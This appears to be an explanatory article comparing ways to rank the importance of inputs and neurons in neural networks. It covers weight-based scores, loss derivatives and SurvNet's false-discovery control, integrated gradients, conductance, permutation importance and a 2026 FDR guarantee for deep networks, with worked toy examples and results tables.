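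Most of the tanh neurons were saturated, but this alone doesn't seem to explain why the weights did poorly. The measure based on the derivative of the loss accounts for the slopes in later layers, and it was also only weakly related to the damage. A saturated neuron may switch between −1 and 1 from one image to another, so its output can carry information about the digit even though its slope is almost zero for each image. Setting the output to zero is also a large change, and a derivative describes only small ones.

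Only vulnerability had a clear positive correlation in every layer. It measures how much information about the digit a layer would lose without a given neuron if the outputs of the other four are known. A neuron that duplicates the others therefore has low vulnerability, however large its weights are.

Duplication can make a neuron dispensable even while it remains active. Gutknecht and colleagues trained more networks while silencing one randomly chosen neuron in a five-neuron layer at each step, which forces the others to compensate. These networks were about as accurate as the ordinary ones, but removing a neuron from that layer reduced their accuracy by less than 0.3 per cent on average, compared with 2.8 to 16.9 per cent in the ordinary networks.

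### Telling inactivity from redundancy

Removing neurons in large groups can help separate these two causes. In *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) did this in ReLU networks that classified small colour photographs and had four hidden layers of 250, 500, 250 and 500 neurons. They ranked the neurons in each layer by how much information their outputs carried about the correct class, then removed them in order from the top or the bottom of the ranking.

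In the third hidden layer, only about 70 of the 250 neurons appeared to be active. Removing those 70 left the network unable to classify images, while removing the other 180 had almost no effect. In the fourth layer, the network could no longer classify images only after about 250 of the 500 neurons were removed, yet 100 of those 250 were enough for full accuracy. Amjad and colleagues conclude that the third layer had many inactive neurons and the fourth had many redundant ones.

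The difference matters when researchers use ablation to test a weight score. A score that gives credit to paths through the 180 neurons in the third layer makes the error that Song and Li describe. The spare neurons in the fourth layer respond to the image and affect the output, so a score of the network's sensitivity should count them. Ablating them does little damage because other neurons supply the same information. A low correlation between weights and ablation damage can therefore mean that the weights are misleading, or just that sensitivity and loss of accuracy are different kinds of importance.

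### From neurons to inputs

All these experiments rank neurons, while Song and Li focused on ranking inputs. Poor scores for neurons do not always lead to a poor ranking of inputs, because inactive neurons cannot change the order of two inputs whose first-layer weights are proportional.

The reverse can also happen. Take two inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the network

A = ReLU(3x₁ + x₂ + 1)

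B = ReLU(−3x₁ + x₂ + 4)

output = A + B

The two neurons have weights of the same size, and each adds 3 to the output on average, so weight size matches their influence exactly. Both neurons are always active, so the network simplifies to 2x₂ + 5. The first input therefore has no effect, but its input-weight sum is 6, against 2 for the second input, and its HVS is 0.75, against 0.25. Only a score that keeps the signs ranks the inputs correctly. Even if L1 regularisation makes weight size a good guide to which neurons matter, the input-weight sum and HVS can still rank the inputs in the wrong order.

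## Measures based on derivatives and removal, and how inactive neurons affect them

Song and Li replaced the weight scores with a derivative rather than correcting them. Derivatives automatically account for inactive neurons, whereas weight scores may overestimate an input whose paths never open. However, a derivative may be close to zero for an input whose paths open only between the data points, and so underestimate its importance.

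### The derivative of the loss

The loss, L, measures how wrong a prediction is, and training adjusts the weights to reduce it. Song and Li calculate how fast the loss changes with input xⱼ at each of the n training examples, then average either the absolute values or the squares:

Sⱼ = (1/n) Σᵢ |∂Lᵢ/∂xⱼ|  or  Sⱼ = (1/n) Σᵢ (∂Lᵢ/∂xⱼ)²

Squaring the derivatives or taking their absolute values stops positive and negative ones from cancelling. Song and Li used squares for their main results and found that using absolute values instead made little difference.

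In a network with one output ŷ, the chain rule splits the derivative into two factors:

∂L/∂xⱼ = ∂L/∂ŷ × ∂ŷ/∂xⱼ

The second factor is the input gradient, so the score depends on the activation slopes, biases and data that a weight score leaves out. In the network with the dead neuron h₁, x₁ correctly gets a score of zero. In the network with the blocked route, the mean absolute scores of x₁ and x₂ are in exactly the right ratio, 0.4 to 1, whereas their path products were 30.4 and 1.

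For the squared error, L = ½(y − ŷ)², the first factor is −e, where e = y − ŷ is the prediction error. In linear regression, the input gradient is the coefficient βⱼ at every example, so the two scores become |βⱼ| times the mean of |e| and βⱼ² times the mean of e². The error terms are the same for all inputs, so both scores rank the inputs by the absolute value of their coefficients.

In a nonlinear network, the error can change the ranking of the inputs, because examples the network predicts badly count for more. Suppose on half the examples the input gradient is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, and the error is 0.1. On the other half, the gradient is 0 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂, and the error is 0.4. The mean absolute gradient of the output is 0.5 for x₁ and 0.25 for x₂, but the loss scores are 0.05 and 0.1, so x₂ ranks first.

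Song and Li chose the loss because it is a single number even when a classifier has many outputs. Horel and Giesecke (2019), in *Significance Tests for Neural Networks*, study networks with one output and average the squared derivative of that output instead. Their score is also proportional to the squared coefficient in linear regression, and it does not shrink as predictions improve.

Pizarroso and colleagues note that derivatives take longer to calculate than Garson's or Olden's weight-based measures, and that the time grows with the size of the network and the dataset. Still, one backward pass gives the derivatives for all the inputs at once.

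### How SurvNet selects inputs

Song and Li built a selection procedure called SurvNet around their score. A ranking alone does not tell an analyst where to stop, so SurvNet adds inputs that are certain to be irrelevant and counts how many of them survive:

1. Create one artificial input, or surrogate, for every real input by shuffling the values in the data table.
2. Train the network on the real inputs and the surrogates together.
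3. Calculate the score of every input.
4. Estimate the false discovery rate by dividing the number of remaining surrogates by the number of remaining real inputs.
5. If the estimate is above the chosen limit, remove the inputs with the lowest scores, whether real or surrogate, and return to step 2, starting from the current weights.
6. Otherwise, remove the remaining surrogates and train the final network.

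The estimate assumes that irrelevant real inputs survive as often as surrogates do. If a tenth of the surrogates survive, about a tenth of the irrelevant real inputs should too. The number of irrelevant real inputs is unknown, so SurvNet uses the total number of real inputs, which makes the estimate slightly too high.

The number of inputs to remove in each round is

m = ε × (1 − η*/η̂) × r₀

rounded up, where r₀ is the number of remaining surrogates, η̂ is the estimated false discovery rate, η* is the limit, and ε is a rate between 0 and 1 that the user chooses. With ε = 1, this is the smallest number of removals that could bring the estimate down to the limit, and it would do so only if every removed input were a surrogate.

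With 784 real inputs and a limit of 0.1, the first round removes 706 of the 1,568 real and surrogate inputs. In one run with 64 relevant inputs, the first round removed 363 surrogates and 343 real inputs. After ten rounds, 68 real inputs and 6 surrogates remained, which gives an estimate of 0.088 (6/68). The 68 real inputs included all 64 relevant ones.

### SurvNet's results

Song and Li ran SurvNet on four kinds of simulated data, each with 784 inputs, of which 64 were relevant. The network had two hidden layers of 40 and 20 ReLU neurons, and the limit on the false discovery rate was 0.1. The results are averages over 25 simulations.

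| Simulation | Relevant inputs kept, of 64 | Estimated false discovery rate | Actual false discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes differ in their averages, independent inputs | 61.92 | 0.093 | 0.105 |
| Classes differ in their averages, correlated inputs | 59.36 | 0.094 | 0.107 |
| Classes differ only in their spread | 23.00 | 0.076 | 0.114 |
| Regression with straight and curved relationships | 63.96 | 0.094 | 0.097 |

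SurvNet found nearly all the relevant inputs in three of the four simulations. The exception was the spread-only simulation, where it started from a network barely better than chance. Removing inputs more slowly in that simulation, with ε = 0.5, kept a larger share of the relevant ones, but the 23 kept at the faster rate were still enough to reduce the error rate to 0.47 per cent.

The selections also varied between runs. When Song and Li repeated the procedure 25 times on the handwritten 4s and 9s, any two runs had about 77 per cent of their selected pixels in common. Using the same surrogates each time raised the overlap only to about 79 per cent, so most of the variation came from training the networks.

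These results show that the whole procedure works, but not that derivatives rank inputs better than weights do. The 2019 preprint does not compare SurvNet with any other importance score. It compares SurvNet only with a t-test, in the spread-only simulation. The t-test found on average 0.20 of the 64 relevant inputs, because it compares means and the means did not differ.

The version published in 2021 adds comparisons with penalties on groups of weights and with several knockoff methods, including DeepPINK, whose score contains a product of weights. SurvNet usually found more relevant inputs than the knockoff methods, although it failed to control the false discovery rate on one dataset with extremely strong correlations. But DeepPINK also has a different network design and selects its inputs in a single step, so its score may not explain the difference in results. Neither version tests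 the claim about weights directly by running SurvNet with a weight score in place of the loss derivative.

### When the gradient misses an important input

Consider a network with one input and one sigmoid:

y = s(100(x − 0.5))

Suppose half the data lie at x = 0.2 and half at x = 0.8. The pre-activations at these two clusters are −30 and 30, so the outputs are almost exactly 0 and 1, respectively. The input completely determines the prediction, yet the sigmoid's slope is about 10⁻¹³ at both clusters, and multiplying it by the weight of 100 gives a gradient of only about 10⁻¹¹.

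If we add a term 0.01x₂ to the output, where x₂ lies between 0 and 1, the output's gradient with respect to x₂ is about a billion times larger than its gradient with respect to x. But x₂ can change the output by at most 0.01, while moving x from one cluster to the other changes it by 1. The weight-based scores are 100 for x and 0.01 for x₂, which ranks the two inputs correctly.

If the targets are 0 and 1 and the loss is squared error, the derivative of the loss is even smaller, about 10⁻²⁴, because the original network's error at each cluster is about 10⁻¹³.

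Accurate predictions at the data points do not determine how steep the function is there. For the two clusters, the straight line (x − 0.2)/0.6 gives the same predictions as the sigmoid network to twelve decimal places, but its gradient is 1.67. This contradicts the claim by Pizarroso and colleagues that the derivatives will be the same whatever the network's structure and training conditions, provided that the network predicts the output precisely enough.

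ReLU networks have the same problem. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the neuron is inactive and the gradient is zero, even though the output would be 0 instead of 1 if x were 0. The path product is −1 × −1 = 1, which correctly indicates that x can matter.

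The weights do not always rescue the ranking, however. Two ReLU neurons can produce almost the same step as the steep sigmoid:

y = ReLU(100x − 49.5) − ReLU(100x − 50.5)

The gradient is zero at both clusters because both neurons are inactive at 0.2, while at 0.8 both are active and their effects cancel. The signed connection-weight sum is also zero (100 − 100). Only an absolute measure, such as the sum of absolute path products, gives x a nonzero importance.

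Many inputs have gaps between their values, such as a yes-or-no answer recorded as 0 or 1. Large networks can also be flat around ordinary examples. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) measured this in Inception, a network that recognises objects in photographs, by darkening images step by step. Above 60 per cent of an image's original brightness, the pattern of activity in the deepest layer measured was almost the same as for the full image, with a cosine distance below 0.01. A gradient at the original image would describe this flat stretch and miss the changes at lower brightness.

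### Averaging gradients along a route

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, avoids the problem by measuring the gradient at many points between the example x and a reference input x′, called the baseline. For photographs, the baseline is usually a black image. The score of input j is

IGⱼ = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × average of ∂F/∂xⱼ along the straight line from x′ to x

where F is the network's output. The scores of all the inputs add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. For f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with a baseline of 0 and an example at 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average is 0.5, and 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the whole change in the output. For the steep sigmoid, a line from 0.2 to 0.8 also gives a score of 1.

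The method uses only gradients, so two networks that compute the same function always get the same scores. Rescaling a neuron therefore doesn't change the scores, though it does change the input-weight sum and HVS. Sundararajan and colleagues show that DeepLIFT can score two equivalent networks differently.

In practice, a program approximates the average with a finite number of steps, which is difficult when a switch is steep. With 5 equal steps from 0.2 to 0.8, the steep sigmoid gets a score of only 0.06, because every step lands on a nearly flat part of the curve. With 10 steps, one lands exactly on the steepest point and the score is 1.53, and with 20 steps it is 1.04. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5 per cent of the correct value, but they needed 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. If the scores do not add up to the change in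 output, as completeness requires, more steps are needed.

Long flat stretches of the line may also distort the scores, because in a large network the gradients there are often small but not zero, and they can add up. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) examines how much these stretches contribute to the scores, and *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) proposes concentrating on the part of the line where the output changes.

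The choice of baseline is a more basic difficulty. For the steep sigmoid, a baseline of 0 gives a score of 1 to examples at 0.8 and almost nothing to those at 0.2, whereas a baseline of 1 gives almost nothing to examples at 0.8 and −1 to those at 0.2. The average absolute score over the data is 0.5 with either baseline, but the explanation of any single prediction depends on the choice. With a black baseline, a black pixel always scores zero, because xⱼ − x′ⱼ is zero. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) points out that the resulting maps therefore often fail to highlight dark objects, and that random noise, a common alternative baseline, is unlike anything the network has seen.

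An inactive neuron can also defeat integrated gradients if it stays inactive along the whole line. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the smaller of two inputs, min(x₁, x₂), which a ReLU network can compute as

x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

A network can compute min(x₁, x₂) as x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Integrated gradients scores the inputs by following the gradient along a straight line, here from the baseline (0, 0) to the example (1, 3). Since x₁ is smaller than x₂ all along the line, the ReLU neuron never activates, and x₁ gets the entire score of 1. But setting x₂ to zero while leaving x₁ at 1 would reduce the output from 1 to 0. The Shapley value gives each input one half. Sundararajan and colleagues regard the choice between the two methods' answers as somewhat subjective.

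### Conductance and the importance of hidden neurons

Song and Li's objection concerned the outgoing weights of hidden neurons, and a version of integrated gradients measures the importance of those neurons directly. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, define the conductance of a hidden neuron as the part of the integrated gradients that passes through it. For neuron h and input j, it is

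(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × average of (∂F/∂h × ∂h/∂xⱼ) along the line from x′ to x

Summing this over the inputs gives the neuron's total conductance. A neuron whose output does not change along the line has zero conductance, however large its outgoing weights are.

In the paper's worked example, a hidden unit is h = 2x and the output is z = min(h, 1). (The paper prints "max", but only "min" fits its description.) At x = 1, the hidden unit equals 2 and the output is capped at 1, so the gradient of z with respect to h is zero. Multiplying the gradient by the unit's activity, a common measure of importance, also gives zero. Conductance averages the product of ∂z/∂h and ∂h/∂x as x goes from a baseline of 0 to 1. The product is 1 × 2 = 2 until x reaches 0.5, and 0 after that. The average is 1, and so is the conductance, which matches the rise in the output from 0 to 1.

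Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on Inception by removing filters, which are groups of neurons that respond to the same pattern at different places in an image. On 100 images, a filter's conductance had a correlation of 0.79 with the fall in the network's score when they removed it. Gradient times activity had a higher correlation, 0.92, but they argue that the test favours this measure because removing one filter at a time is so similar to taking a derivative.

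Conductance did better in a second test, which used each measure to choose five filters and trained a new classifier on those filters alone to tell five kinds of image apart. Averaged over four such tasks, accuracy was 68.85 per cent with conductance and 56.94 per cent with gradient times activity. The main drawback of conductance is that its computation scaled poorly in the software used, which limited the removal test to 100 images.

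### Shuffling and removing inputs

Another way to avoid flat slopes is not to use derivatives at all. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, define the shuffling score as the rise in loss:

importance of input j = loss after shuffling xⱼ − loss on the original data

In the steep sigmoid network, shuffling moves about half the examples to the other cluster. The network then predicts each of them incorrectly, so the mean squared error rises from 0 to about 0.5, even though the gradient at the clusters is tiny.

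Shuffling requires no retraining, but it requires at least one pass through the data for each input, or at least 1,046 passes for the 1,046 genes in Song and Li's data. Integrated gradients with 50 steps would score all the genes in 50 forward and backward passes.

The greatest weakness of shuffling appears when inputs are correlated, because shuffling one input separately from the others can create combinations that never occur. Hooker and Mentch give the example of a model that includes sex and pregnancy, which would have to make predictions for pregnant men after shuffling. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) mention retired children in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*.

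These impossible examples can activate neurons that are dead on the real data. Take the network

y = x₃ + 10 ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 0.5)

where x₁ and x₂ are always equal, x₃ is independent of them, each input is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the target is x₃. On real data the neuron's pre-activation is always −0.5, so the network simply outputs x₃ and makes no errors. Shuffling x₁ pushes the pre-activation above zero in an eighth of cases and raises the mean squared error to about 0.52. Shuffling x₃ raises it to only 0.17. The method therefore ranks x₁ above x₃, the only input that affects any real prediction. The path products, 10 and 1, give the same wrong order, while the gradient gets it right.

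Hooker and Mentch found a similar bias in trained networks with one hidden layer of 20 neurons. The target was a weighted sum of ten inputs plus a little noise. When all the inputs were independent, shuffling ranked them correctly. When the first two had a correlation of 0.9, shuffling ranked them above three other inputs that also had a coefficient of 1, and often above one with a coefficient of 1.2. A linear regression on the same data kept the right order because it had learned the linear relationship and could extend that relationship to combinations outside the data.

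Borgonovo and colleagues restrict the shuffling to keep the examples realistic. They convert each input to a normal scale, predict it from the other inputs, and shuffle only the part that the others do not predict. They prove that the new examples follow the same distribution as the real ones if the converted inputs are jointly normal. The score then measures only the information that an input does not share with the others. In the example with x₁ = x₂, nothing is left to shuffle, so both inputs score zero. That is correct for this network, but two identical inputs would score zero even if the network relied heavily on them.

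Retraining the network without the input avoids impossible examples, and the score doesn't use any neuron's slope. But the extra training takes a lot of computation, and Pizarroso and colleagues warn that removing inputs one after another may give results that depend on the order and on each network's starting conditions. The score also describes the data rather than the original network.

### Guarantees against false discoveries

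SurvNet's estimate of the false discovery rate worked well in simulations, but Song and Li did not prove that it always would. Horel and Giesecke used the average squared gradient of the output as an input's score and proved a result that gives a test of whether the score is larger than chance would produce. Their proof covers only networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid neurons. It also assumes that data can occur anywhere in the inputs' range, which rules out the two isolated clusters where the steep sigmoid's gradient fails.

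*Provable FDR Control for Deep Feature Selection* (Sawaya, 2026) extends the guarantee to deep networks. The first layer must be fully connected, but the later layers can have any width, depth and activation function. The score is the sum of the output's gradients, with their signs kept, over the training examples.

In the proof, the first-layer weights start out random, with no preferred direction. Sawaya assumes that the target depends on a few weighted sums of the inputs and that, apart from those sums, the inputs have no preferred direction either. Gradient descent preserves this symmetry at every step, so the score of an irrelevant input behaves like a random draw from a normal distribution centred on zero.

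To use this fact, the method splits the data in half and trains a separate network on each half. A relevant input should usually get scores with the same sign from both networks, while an irrelevant one is equally likely to get the same sign or opposite signs. In the experiments, each input's statistic is the smaller of its two absolute scores, made negative if the signs differ. The method uses the large negative values to set its threshold, much as DeepPINK does. Sawaya proves that the false discovery rate stays at or below the chosen limit as the number of inputs grows.

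The theorem's assumptions exclude much real data, including discrete inputs, distributions with several peaks, and some kinds of correlated inputs. The share of inputs that are relevant must also not shrink to zero as the number of inputs grows, so the theorem does not cover a handful of relevant genes among many thousands. Training must use plain stochastic gradient descent for a number of steps fixed in advance, which excludes Adam and stopping when the validation error stops improving.

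The theorem does not guarantee that the method will find the relevant inputs, because signed gradients can cancel. Sawaya notes that an input whose effect is symmetric around zero, as in y = x², can have an average gradient of zero. The theorem also gives no reason to prefer gradients over weights, since the symmetry argument works for any score that multiplies the first-layer weights by quantities from the later layers, regardless of which neurons are active. The signed connection-weight sum has this form, so the same normal approximation applies to its scores for irrelevant inputs.

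Sawaya also compared the method with the Neural Gaussian Mirror, which calculates its statistics from connection weights. The data had 500 independent, normally distributed inputs, of which 250 were relevant, and the limit on the false discovery rate was 0.1. The gradient method used a network with four hidden layers of ReLU neurons.

| Examples | Gradients: false discovery rate | Gradients: power | Weights: false discovery rate | Weights: power |
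|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.075 | 0.830 | 0.086 | 0.851 |
| 1,000 | 0.060 | 0.186 | 0.131 | 0.658 |
| 500 | 0.087 | 0.031 | 0.242 | 0.380 |

With 2,000 examples, the two methods did about equally well. With fewer examples, the weight method found far more of the relevant inputs but exceeded the limit, while the gradient method stayed within the limit but found very few. The scores may not be the cause of this difference, because the gradient method trains each network on only half the data. The weight method used a smaller network with two hidden layers, and Sawaya shortened its computation by first discarding at least half the inputs.
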